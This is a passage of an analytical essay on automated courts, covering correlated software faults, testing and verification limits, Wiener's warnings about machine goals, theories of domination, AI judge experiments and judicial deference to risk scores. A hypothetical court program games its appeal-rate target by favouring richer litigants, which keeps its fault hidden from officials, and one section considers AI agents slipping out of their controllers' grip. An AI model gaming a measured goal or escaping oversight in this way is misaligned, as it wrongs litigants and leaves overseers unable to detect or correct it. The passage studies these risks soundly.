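Finally, engineers have an old remedy for ordinary programming faults, called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the method to 1978 and says it stayed mostly within safety-critical work because each extra version cost as much as the first. Language models have made programs so cheap that people have started to experiment with many versions again.

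The remedy depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of this assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification, the document that states what a program must do. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. After the programs passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran them through a million more and compared every answer with that of a reference program that had already come through several million.

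Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Programs from both universities shared the faults, so a common teacher does not explain them.

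Some of the faults were slips. One programmer typed the coordinate of the wrong point, which made the program fail 1,297 of the million tests. A fault that rare has about a 77% chance of getting through 200 random tests. The shared faults were more obscure. A program could test whether three radar points lay on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them was 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer remembered only one of these values. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that keeps a limited number of digits. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the shared faults.

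A vote among three programs would still have removed most of the failures, though it would have left far more than if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed, on average, 702 times in a million. As a rough estimate from the counts in the paper, among three programs picked at random from the 27, two or more would fail together about 37 times in a million. If failures were independent, that would happen about once in a million.

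Knight and Leveson tested one problem, with programs of at most 1,004 lines, and they say the result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they complain of inaccurate statements about their work. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. They suggest an explanation that would matter for courts, which is that testing may remove individual mistakes first and leave the ones that everybody finds natural to make.

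A ministry that bought judging programs from three suppliers and let them vote would probably get the same mixed result. The vote would catch one team's typing error but be less effective against misreadings of a badly drafted section of the statute, which all three teams are likely to misread in the same way. Suppliers who train their models on the same law reports may have even more in common than the students at two universities did.

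### How many tests would be enough

Even a 1% error rate means 10,000 wrong decisions in a million cases. Human judges might do no better, but their mistakes are more scattered. Suppose 500 judges hear 2,000 cases each, and a particular rule comes up in 2% of them. A judge who misreads the rule gets 40 cases wrong, while a program with the same misreading that decides all million cases gets 20,000 wrong. Statisticians would call this a correlated error, meaning that one fault produces the same wrong result in every similar case.

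A correlated error has one advantage, which is that a single correction repairs every future case. Somebody must find it first, and the usual way to look is to run test cases. Suppose a ministry wants to show that its software errs in fewer than one case in 10,000. If the true error rate is p, the chance that the software gets through n random tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. (The same formula, turned round to give the chance of at least one failure, appears in Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper about aircraft and reactors.) To be 95% confident, the ministry needs enough tests that software with an error rate of one in 10,000 would pass them all only 5% of the time:

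(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

The ministry therefore needs about 30,000 test cases with no errors. If one error turns up, it needs about 47,000 cases in total to make the same claim.

| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed, all correct | Wrong decisions per million cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
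| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 1 |

The UAE's Ministry of Justice tested its language model on 10,000 past case files. Even with a perfect score on that test, the model's error rate could be as high as about three in 10,000, or 300 wrong decisions in a million.

These numbers are manageable for a busy court. Butler and Finelli wanted a chance of failure of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, and calculated that a single test machine would have to run for more than a million years. A parking tribunal doesn't need that level of reliability, and a large one could assemble 30,000 old cases in an afternoon. But each test case must come with the right answer. The radar experiment had a reference program to supply the answers, while a court has only what human judges decided. If the judges were wrong in 1% of cases, 300 of the 30,000 model answers would be wrong too. Faultless software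 would then appear to fail 300 times, and software that copied the judges' mistakes would pass every test.

Random tests are also bad at finding faults in rarely used rules. If a wrong rule affects 50 cases in a million, there is a 22% chance that a run of 30,000 tests contains none of them, so the software can pass and still decide all 50 wrongly. The test result also applies only to the version tested. When programmers repair a fault or add a new statute, they create a different program, and the old result is weaker evidence that it works.

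### What a proof can do

Formal verification is a stronger method than testing. Programmers write the specification in mathematical language and then prove that the code obeys it for every possible input, including rare cases. A proof could show that a benefits program never crashes, never pays out a negative sum and always reaches a result. It could also have caught the shared faults in the radar programs. According to Knight and Leveson, the specification for those programs was correct, and the faults arose because the students had misunderstood geometry and computer arithmetic.

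So step 3 of the reply is too sweeping. A proof can remove whole classes of fault, and a determined ministry with enough money could have a rules program that does exactly what its specification requires. The reply still holds because a proof doesn't show that the specification itself is right. Software, as Butler and Finelli put it, is correct or incorrect only "with respect to its specification". If the lawyers who wrote the specification mistakenly put "under 65", a program that turns away every 65-year-old can still be proved correct. People would still have to check that the specification matches the statute, and since the statute is in ordinary English, they have to do that by reading both.

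There is no agreed specification of "reasonable notice", and the problem is worse for a language model that writes judgments. A programmer can guarantee that every case cited in a draft exists in the law reports, but nobody can yet define mathematically what it means for a case to support the point it is cited for, let alone for the judgment to be right. The hardest mistakes to remove are therefore errors in the specification rather than in how the software carries it out.

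### Wiener's warning and Samuel's answer

Norbert Wiener thought mistakes of this kind were a reason to fear machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) began by attacking the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He also rejected the conclusion people drew from this belief, that humans must always be able to interfere with whatever they make.

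His example was IBM's checkers program. A simple game program gives fixed weights to things like the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest total. The IBM program also stopped from time to time to review its past games and change the weights to those that best fitted the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the man who had programmed it, and he could no longer predict its moves.

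Wiener next argued that even if people can eventually understand any machine they build, it may have finished its work by then. He imagined a bottle factory that runs on an instruction to produce as much as possible. Its owner goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped. This argument is weaker for a single trial, which can pause, than for a court system, where wrong rulings can pile up for months before anyone sees a pattern.

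Wiener also feared machines that do precisely what people ask. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener warned that the purpose people put into a machine must be what they really want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Four years later, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he applied the same point to military computers, warning that a machine with a badly chosen definition of victory could win a war technically and destroy everything. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, lists the warning about purpose among the early ones that led to present-day research on making AI systems pursue what people want.

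A court could have the same problem. Suppose a ministry wants good judgments but cannot measure quality, so it programs its software to minimize successful appeals. The software detects that rich litigants appeal and poor ones mostly do not. It can then reduce successful appeals by deciding doubtful cases for the richer side, and the ministry concludes from the lower number that judgments have improved. The code has no fault, and a formal proof would confirm that it follows its instructions. The error is in the goal, and officials cannot detect it from the number of successful appeals because the software keeps that number low. Human error has therefore caused humans to lose control.

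Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints parts of his reply. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them using the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who thought otherwise either believed in magic or believed that human will was an illusion. Two years later, Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

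Samuel and Wiener were partly answering different questions. Samuel explained where a machine's goals come from, and Wiener asked whether anybody could still step in. In the imaginary court, Samuel is right that every intention leads back to the ministry. Favouring the rich is a subsidiary intention, which the software derived from a human instruction. But knowing where the intention came from does not help the people who lost their cases, or the ministry, which does not know that anything is wrong.

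Samuel also gives little support to the reply about human error. He found machines reassuring because he believed they do what their programmers intend, apart from what he called "an infrequent case of malfunctioning". The reply is reassuring only if malfunctions are common and permanent.

Wiener had once been calm about machines. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes him as writing in 1952 that their dangers were only those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. At that time the human origin of the errors reassured him. By 1960 he had machines that learned to consider, and it no longer did. Samuel never changed his mind. He judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified", and in a draft of the same comments he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". His judgment was fair for the record up to 1981, but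 computers then held hardly any authority over people, so that record is weak evidence about machines that do.

### Premises that could complete the reply

The simplest way to get from step 4 to step 5 is to assume that flawed systems cannot hold power, an empirical claim that is false as a general rule. Human courts have always made mistakes and kept their authority. Software can do the same, as Colorado's public benefits system suggests. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) describes how a moderately complex application could require a county worker to go through 80 screens and copy data by hand between them. In 2008 the state repaid $9.4 million to the federal Department of Agriculture because of errors in processing food assistance, some of which may have been the workers' own. Families faced delays that made the news, but the system kept processing applications. The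 Colorado General Assembly has now required a redesign that replaces the technology by July 2028, twenty years after the repayment.

Colorado also partly supports the other side, since the system's faults eventually led to its replacement. But this happened because a legislature outside the system could vote to replace it. The weaker claim that very bad systems lose power is easier to believe. If a court's rulings were no better than coin tosses, people would take their disputes elsewhere. A system with an error rate of 1% is far more reliable than that. Most people who deal with it have no complaint, and if it makes fewer mistakes than the judges before it, the 10,000 who do have one will find it hard to win support for going back.

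A defender of this view could instead argue that flawed systems always need human correctors. This is also an empirical claim. A court program with a wrong rule needs correction to decide cases well, but not to keep running. It will go on issuing orders whether or not anyone repairs it, and the orders will take effect as long as officials carry them out. People will correct it if they notice the error, know what the right answer would have been, and have the authority to impose it. They would lose the first two abilities if they fell out of practice and the law became unreadable, and they would lose the authority if the court heard challenges to its own powers. In the 1964 interview, Wiener named a less dramatic obstacle, "intellectual laziness", meaning people's readiness to leave everything to the machine. This is also a human error, but users make it, and it weakens the argument because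 it makes them less likely to correct the system.

Humans could also lose control of the courts without any mistake that someone could correct. The first type of risk in *TASRA* covers harm for which no single institution is mainly responsible. A gradual handover of the courts to machines, in which each step looks sensible, would be one example. Removing every fault from the software would speed up the handover, because people have fewer reasons to resist better software.

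A more modest version of this view is that flawed systems keep humans in control as long as someone who can recognise an error also has the power to overrule the machine. This is plausible, and evidence from real systems can test how often it holds. But it comes close to assuming its conclusion, because if such a person exists, humans have already kept control, and the errors are only occasions to use it.

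The last premise is that flawed systems should never have full authority. This is a moral claim, and probably what many people who make the reply have in mind. Error alone cannot justify it, because human judges are also flawed and the same rule would close every court. One possible difference between machines and judges is correlated error, since a single fault in a program can wrong thousands of people at once. Another is that a judge can explain her decision, and if the explanation is bad, a higher court can overturn it or a legislature can remove her. These are good reasons to keep a human in charge of a court, but they do not show that people will do so, and governments often do what they should not. With this premise, step 5 has to change from "machines will not dominate people" to "people should not let them", which those who fear machine rule have said from the start.

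## The view that what is at stake is power between people

Norbert Wiener worried less about a governing machine than about the people who would use one. Several writers on automated courts also ask who would gain power over whom, and treat the machine as the means. Some expect officials to lose the power to bend the law for people they like and against people they don't. Others expect a few companies and governments to take over power that thousands of judges now hold separately.

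### The kind master

The philosophers Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automation would free people. They start from Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, neo-republicanism, which is unrelated to the American Republican Party. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with her. She can do what she wants, but only as long as her master allows it, so she has good reason to flatter him. Pettit calls her situation domination.

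Pettit's definition of domination has three conditions. The dominator must be an agent, such as a person or a company, so a storm or an economic system doesn't count. The agent must be able to intentionally interfere with someone's choices, even if it never does. And this power must be arbitrary, which for Pettit means that nobody controls how the agent uses it. The remedy is therefore to control the powerful. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", this has worked if people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

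The rule of law partly achieves this, but somebody has to apply the law. American police may stop and search a person on "reasonable suspicion". The phrase is vague, and courts often defer to the officer's reading of it, so whether a citizen gets searched depends on one officer's decision. Pettit accepts discretion of this kind if people can contest the decision, the official has earned trust by local standards, citizens have equal influence over the law, and the law rests on reasons that everyone can accept. Someone who loses under those conditions has had "tough luck". Sparks and Jayaram reply that governments rarely meet the conditions, and that even where they do, the person being searched is still subject to another person's choice. They also reject the claim that having laws at all requires accepting discretion, since software can apply a rule without an officer.

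Proponents of this view argue that software cannot dominate anyone in Pettit's sense because it has no will. It applies the same rule to every case, so people can plan their lives around that rule. It also has no moods, and deference does not affect it. A defendant who buys a suit for his sentencing and rehearses his remorse is doing, on a smaller scale, what a slave does to please a master. He would have no reason to do this before a machine.

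Sparks and Jayaram make a similar argument about equality. Officials can read a rule in bad faith to serve their own ends, which a machine does not have. They also borrow an idea from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who sees an advantage in people inheriting most of their laws. The dead cannot be anyone's social superiors, so obeying their laws does not put anyone beneath a living person. Sparks and Jayaram think the same is true of obeying a machine.

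### Whose tool it is

One objection to the idea of machine domination is that the machine does what its makers want. The term "reasonable suspicion" is still vague when software applies it, so a programmer or a set of training data determines what it means. Discretion therefore moves from police officers to the people who design the software.

Sparks and Jayaram give two answers. The modest one is that a general decision made in advance is better than a fresh decision about each person. They quote another republican, Frank Lovett, who argues that even people living under unfair rules gain something once the rules are public, because they know what to expect and need not curry favour. The more ambitious answer is that automation can pass Pettit's test for good laws. Elected representatives, or people they appoint, would have to introduce the system. Citizens would need a way to contest its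 decisions, and the system could give weight only to factors that everyone can accept. A bank's loan software meets none of these conditions, and Sparks and Jayaram agree that it merely passes on the bankers' will.

The condition that citizens can contest decisions creates a problem, because an appeal to a human brings back human discretion. Sparks and Jayaram see this and suggest it may be a reason to automate appeals as well. They would then be recommending fully automated justice on the ground that it makes people freer, but appeals were supposed to be one of the citizen's means of controlling the system. If only the system can hear complaints about the system, the citizen has to rely on elected politicians to notice that something is wrong, and one wronged litigant has little influence over an election.

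They spend the last third of their article on doubts of their own. Most people would feel uneasy about a machine sending them to prison, even if the sentence were perfectly just, and a theory concerned only with removing bad relationships cannot explain why. They don't think it is enough to say that a machine never has to live under its own rulings, since a judge is also unlikely to stand trial. They prefer the explanation that people judge their judges. A defendant can blame or resent a human official, and the official can feel it, which makes officials a little vulnerable to those they rule. A citizen can still criticise a machine or complain about it, but has no clear target for resentment. The designer is a possible target, but can often claim, sometimes truthfully, that nobody could have foreseen the result.

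Sparks and Jayaram say they are "not entirely sure" whether a democracy needs this kind of blame or can manage with complaints alone. Their argument is stronger for a local magistrate who lives among the people she sentences than for a judge who decides on paper and never meets them. Many tribunals already decide cases on paper this way, and they have given up most of what Sparks and Jayaram fear losing.

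### A machine that ignored sympathy

The case for replacing discretion assumes that a machine would follow the law and ignore what it is supposed to ignore. Coan and Surden (2025) trace this hope back at least to Jeremy Bentham and the legal formalists, who wanted law so clear and precise that the judge's personality would hardly matter. They find the same appeal in the seeming neutrality of language models.

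Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested whether a language model behaves like this. They reused an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Each judge decided an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The case had four versions, in which the defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. A judge who cares only about the law should respond to whether the decision followed precedent and ignore how sympathetic the defendant seems.

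The judges did roughly the reverse. The defendant's character influenced them, and precedent had much less effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent and took no notice of the defendant, as had the law students who took part in the original research. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it outright to consider sympathy. According to their summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the model would mention the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. (A language model, Claude, wrote the summary, and Posner and Saran lightly edited it.)

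In 2026 they reported a second experiment, on choice of law (deciding which place's law applies to a dispute that crosses borders). University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave that April, reports that human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. The researchers counted any departure from the law as an error, though they allowed that a judge applying a loose standard may be using the freedom it gives her.

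Republicans like Pettit should find these results encouraging. A prisoner whose appeal depends on whether three strangers find him likeable is in their power in the way Pettit objects to. Posner draws the opposite lesson. He asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges, and he thinks experienced judges depart from the rules because they have learned when a rule produces injustice. The experiments show that judges and models differ, but neither conclusion follows, because the researchers had no independent measure of which decisions were just. The evidence is also limited, since only about eight judges saw each version of the war crimes case if the researchers split the 31 evenly. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

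Rigid rule-following also affects who holds power. A judge who bends a harsh rule for a sympathetic defendant exercises power over him, but she also takes some away from whoever wrote the rule. A machine that never bends the rule leaves all of that power with the rule-writer. In these tests, Posner and Saran could not make the model more lenient by instructing it, so a ministry that wanted a more merciful court might have to go to the company that trains the model.

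Posner's lecture raises a further difficulty for Sparks and Jayaram, who want every decision to rest on reasons that all citizens can accept. A language model will supply acceptable reasons on request, but Posner doubts that those reasons produced the decision. If they did not, a litigant who refutes them has not addressed its real cause. For a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

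### Thousands of judges or one supplier

England has 3,174 judicial posts, according to *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023). The people who hold them work in separate courts across the country, and no one person can tell them all how to decide. If one is biased or incompetent, another can overrule the decision. Valvoda and colleagues argue that better software might solve some problems, such as judging whether a witness is honest, but that centralised power would remain a problem however good the software gets. Automation saves money by having fewer people decide more cases, which leaves fewer people to check each other.

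Some legal scholars recommend going far in this direction. In one proposal that Valvoda and colleagues describe, a few policymakers would set goals, such as cutting traffic accidents by 40%, and software would write the rules to achieve them. Litigants would have little chance to appeal, and anyone who disliked a rule would have to lobby the policymakers. This would remove the discretion of every judge in the country, as Sparks and Jayaram want, but it would give the policymakers more discretion than any judge has ever had, since they could choose the goals and everyone else would have to follow the resulting rules.

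In *Automatic Authorities*, a philosophical essay on power and AI, Lazar (2024) measures power by how strongly it affects people, how much of their lives it reaches, and how many of them one holder can affect. A judge's power over a defendant is very strong but covers only the cases in her own courtroom. Lazar contrasts this with the risk score COMPAS. Before such products existed, anyone who wanted to influence bail decisions in several American jurisdictions at once had to go through legislatures and courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could do it by choosing one definition of fairness over another, and the choice affected thousands of cases.

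Lazar argues that it is not enough for those with power to choose well. For any use of power, he asks what it is for, how the holder exercises it, and who the holder is. Good results settle only the first question. As an example of power in the wrong hands, he cites a decision by Google and Apple during the Covid-19 pandemic. Phones could warn people who had been near an infected person, and the two companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not help public health workers who traced contacts by hand. The companies may have struck the right balance, but Lazar thinks public health authorities should have made the decision.

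Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When ‘Your Honor’ Is a Robot?*, an article for *The Nation*, makes the same complaint with less restraint. He describes human judges' courts as built by white people for white people, and expects AI justice to reproduce their racism and add faults of its own. Private businesses are designing it for profit and keep the software closed, so a litigant cannot examine its reasoning or argue against it on appeal. Mystal also warns that an owner who dislikes the outcomes can secretly change the software. He writes as a polemicist and generalises about products that differ from each other. But the makers of Learned Hand, the Los Angeles program, have published no test results, so in that case the public has to rely on the supplier's claims.

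A government could avoid private owners by building its own system, as the UAE's Ministry of Justice has tried to do. This would address the profit motive but concentrate power further. The state is a party to every criminal prosecution and to many other cases, and it would also own the system that decides them. Publishing the code would do little to check that power if the system were a language model, which has no written rules for a lawyer to read.

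Competition between suppliers may not spread power either. Valvoda and colleagues expect that one or two could come to dominate the market. Several might survive, but *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) predicts that most legal software will run on a handful of underlying models, because the best models are so much better than the rest. One company's model might then draft a statute, advise the lawyers on both sides of a case and decide it. Kolt calls the likely result a legal monoculture, in which the values of a few models spread throughout the legal system. His article is largely about machines more capable than any that exist, but this part of the argument depends only on the present market, in which Learned Hand already relies on models from three companies.

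### When every offence leads to a penalty

Courts have limited time, which restricts how much of the law the state can enforce. Prosecutors drop minor cases, and police ignore most small offences, partly because nobody could process them all. Kolt argues that AI could remove this limit and create "perfect enforcement", in which the state discovers and penalises even the smallest breach of the law. Automating the courts would remove the last bottleneck, but the state would also need a way to detect the offences.

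The effect can be large even if no statute changes. Suppose the fine for a minor offence is £100 and the police catch one offender in fifty, so each offence costs the offender £2 on average. If cameras catch everyone and a machine convicts them all, each offence costs £100. The deterrent is fifty times stronger, though parliament has not voted on the change. Lazar argues more generally that automatic penalties make a threat weightier, just as harsher penalties do.

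Kolt worries most that people could no longer resist unjust laws. Civil disobedience depends on breaking a law publicly for long enough to persuade others that the law is wrong. People who want to challenge a law in court often have to break it first, and under perfect enforcement they could be punished before anyone heard their argument.

Someone who shares Sparks and Jayaram's view could answer that officials have the most power when enforcement is patchy. An officer who can fine only one driver in fifty chooses which one, and often chooses the same sort of person. If every speeding driver gets a ticket, including members of parliament, the law will either gain general support or be repealed within a year. This is a good answer so long as enforcement reaches everyone. Valvoda and colleagues value equality before the law for a similar reason: lawmakers who suffer under a bad rule have a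 motive to fix it.

But whoever controls a system of perfect enforcement can also suspend it selectively. Kolt warns that companies could direct their systems not to enforce certain laws when it suits their business, and that authoritarian governments could use them to stifle dissent. A government that can detect every offence can still ignore those of its friends. Whoever decides the exceptions then holds the discretion that used to belong to thousands of police officers, many of whom would have balked at a plainly political order.

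### An update overnight

An invented example shows where the two positions differ. A country has automated its housing courts, and 50,000 eviction cases are waiting for a decision. The law lets tenants who owe rent stay for another six months if leaving would cause "serious hardship". Software from a private company decides who qualifies. On Monday, it would find hardship in 30% of the waiting cases, or 15,000 households. That night the company installs a new version, which would find hardship in 22%, or 11,000.

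The change affects more households than the net drop of eight percentage points. If 5,000 households lose the extra six months and 1,000 others gain them, 6,000 outcomes have changed, or 12% of the total, but an official who looks only at the average will see a net loss of 4,000. By contrast, a human judge who changed her mind overnight could alter only the cases in her own court.

Replacing one language model with another can change what a statute means without anyone amending it. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner calls the choice of a language model "an exercise of legal judgment". He is writing about contract law, where lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise to keep or an option to perform or pay. A change of model can settle a question like that without anyone intending it. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, so he has no obvious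 reason to exaggerate the influence of such companies.

The update defeats Sparks and Jayaram's modest answer to the objection about tools. They argued that rules fixed in advance are better than decisions about individuals because the rules presumably don't change from one case to the next, but the update does change them. A tenant might plan her defence around advice she took on Monday that is wrong by Tuesday, and she cannot know this unless the company announces the change.

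Who, if anyone, dominates her depends partly on why the company acted. If it also sells software to large landlords and wanted to please them, it clearly dominates her, because it is an agent that interfered on purpose and nobody controlled it. Suppose instead that the company switched to a cheaper model and never noticed the effect on hardship claims. Then it has not intentionally interfered with anyone. But Pettit's kind master dominates his slave without interfering with her, because he could interfere. By the same reasoning, the company dominated the tenants on Monday, before it changed anything, because it could have changed their cases whenever it liked.

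In a different scenario, parliament narrows the definition of hardship, the ministry orders a matching update, and experts test and publish the new version before it takes effect. The same 6,000 outcomes may change, and the same families may have to leave. Under Pettit's theory, though, the families are not dominated so long as they can also contest the result, because citizens control the power that affected them. Sparks and Jayaram are right that automation can meet republican standards, but this requires a good deal of law governing the machine's use. For example, a statute might require courts to decide pending cases with the version in force when those cases began, even if that version has known faults.

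Tenants would struggle to challenge the original, secret update. Valvoda and colleagues discuss *State v. Loomis*, an American case in which a defendant objected that he could not test the risk score used in his sentencing because a company kept the method secret. The court ruled against him because the data behind the score was public. Courts in such cases have also been reassured that an identifiable human, the trial judge, remains responsible for the sentence. The housing court in the example has no such person. If later courts continued to tolerate secrecy but forgot why earlier courts had allowed it, the company would be accountable to no one.

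### A ruler without a will

By Pettit's definition, a machine with no will cannot dominate anybody, and only its controllers can. Suppose that the housing company goes bankrupt and its engineers leave, but the software keeps deciding cases, officials keep carrying out its orders, and nobody knows how to change it. The company dominated the tenants while it existed. Now there is no agent behind the rulings, so Pettit's definition oddly implies that the tenants are free of domination, even though they still lose their homes and have nobody left to sue.

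Some philosophers would say the definition of domination is at fault. Dorothea Gädeke, whom Sparks and Jayaram discuss, imagines an armed mugger in a park in a sexist society. He can overpower both men and women, but the law will punish him properly only if he attacks a man. In her view, women are dominated even when the park is empty, because the arrangement itself gives them lower standing. Sparks and Jayaram concede that if domination works like this, republicans have no special reason to favour automation. A court that nobody controls could then dominate people without wanting anything. But Gädeke's example depends on some people ranking below others. A machine that ignored everyone's objections equally would not create such a ranking, though it could preserve one if it had learned from a sexist society's rulings.

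The comparison with inherited law also fails here. Kolodny could be untroubled by laws made by people now dead because the living can repeal them. If a court has escaped control, nobody can repeal its rulings, so people would be under the authority of the past without that remedy.

Lazar asks about power instead of domination, and his account doesn't require whatever holds power to have a will. He thinks something very likely has power over a person if it can substantially affect them, could have done otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. He treats a system that follows pre-programmed rules as a tool of the people who installed it. But a system that has learned its own rules, and works too fast and on too large a scale for its owners to control, may hold power itself. The abandoned housing software affects people and has no controller. It is harder to say whether it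 "could have done otherwise", which may depend on whether it still learns from new cases.

By this standard the controllers can lose control long before they go bankrupt. The company that switched to a cheaper model and didn't notice the effect owned the software and could have reversed the change, but it didn't know there was anything to reverse. It had power on paper that nobody was using in practice. Lazar begins his essay with a 1926 passage by the philosopher John Dewey about a tool that becomes master as if it had a will, "not because it has a will but because man has not".

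The assumption that machines have no will is less safe than it was. Sparks and Jayaram concede in a note that people could properly blame or resent a very advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, though in 2022 they could call that prospect remote. Such a will would also undercut their claim that software cannot dominate anyone. Kolt suggests that AI agents that pursue complex goals on their own might direct the enforcement of the law themselves, in new and unpredictable ways, if their controllers lost control of them. Such an agent could meet all three of Pettit's conditions, and the fear of machine rule would then be a fear of domination in the strict sense.

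If the court's controllers lost control of it, the people under its authority would both gain and lose. A dictator can use a court he controls to jail his critics, and some of those critics might be safer if he lost control of it. But dictators grow old, need allies and can be frightened, and companies have shareholders and assets that a government can seize. These weaknesses give their subjects something to bargain with, which they would not have against a machine without a will.

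One of the two dangers may also lead to the other. People who control an automated court and want to keep that control to themselves have reason to hide how it works, block appeals to outsiders and remove anyone with the authority to overrule it. Each step protects their power over other people, but it also removes a safeguard they would need if the software began to decide cases in ways they had not intended.

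## Whether judges keep deciding for themselves once a machine advises them

Humans can also lose control of a court without anybody planning it, if judges stop disagreeing with the machine that advises them. The law would still name a human as the decision-maker, but the software would in effect choose the outcomes, as it does when judges sign its drafts unread.

Courts have a reason to keep a judge's signature on decisions even if it means little. People regard machine adjudication as less fair than human judging. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people rated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration, and finds that it helps if a human consults the algorithm's recommendation and keeps the final say. But someone who only knows the procedure can't tell how hard the human thought, so a court could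 win public acceptance with a review that never changes a result.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in aviation and medical diagnosis, and adds that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for their decisions. Results from pilots and doctors are therefore a poor guide to how judges would respond to a machine's advice.

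How often judges agree with the software is also a poor measure of how much they defer to it. A judge and a program that both assess cases correctly will agree most of the time without either influencing the other. Researchers need to know what judges would have decided without the advice, and the most reliable way to find out is to withhold it in randomly chosen cases.

### A bail score in Wisconsin

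Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people who have just been arrested. The score combines nine factors, mostly criminal history, and does not use race or gender. A fixed formula turns it into a recommendation of either cash bail, which the person must deposit with the court, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Kosuke Imai and others, 2020) first analysed the trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data, and these shares come from its counts.

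| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge gave a signature bond when the formula recommended one | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Without seeing the recommendation, the judge reached the same result seven times in ten. Seeing it raised that share by about 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly four points either way. This means that seeing it changed nearly one in five of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it. The effect is real, but small compared with what we would expect if judges approved whatever the machine suggested. Seeing the recommendation also changed which people had to pay bail, but hardly changed how many.

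(The 70% figure has misled some readers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, give it as the rate at which judges who saw the score followed it. It is the rate for judges who did not.)

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the advice improved decisions. This is hard to establish, because nobody can observe whether a person who had to post bail would have behaved if released without it. Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose that each group contains 1,000 people, and that judges release 600 harmless people without bail in one group and 620 in the other. The total number of harmless people is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so judges in the second group must have imposed bail on about 20 fewer of them. The released people who offended can be counted directly, and adding the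 difference in their number between the groups gives the difference in total errors.

On this measure, the score made no detectable difference to the judge's accuracy. Always following the score would have led to worse decisions, mainly by imposing bail on people who would have caused no trouble, so it was useful that the judge could disagree with it. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have led to worse decisions. The score's main fault was harshness, and judges who saw it moved further towards it when it was harsh than when it was lenient, though with these numbers the difference could be due to chance.

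The Wisconsin trial covers one county and very simple software. A second randomised trial of the same score, in Utah, provides the data for *Triage Score* (2026), so evidence on the score will no longer come from Wisconsin alone.

### Kentucky and Virginia: overrides over time

A trial of this kind provides little evidence about what happens after years of use. Judges could defer more as they get used to the advice and lose practice, as the argument for a self-reinforcing loop predicts. The longest records, from Kentucky and Virginia, suggest the opposite, but they are old and cover scores much simpler than a language model.

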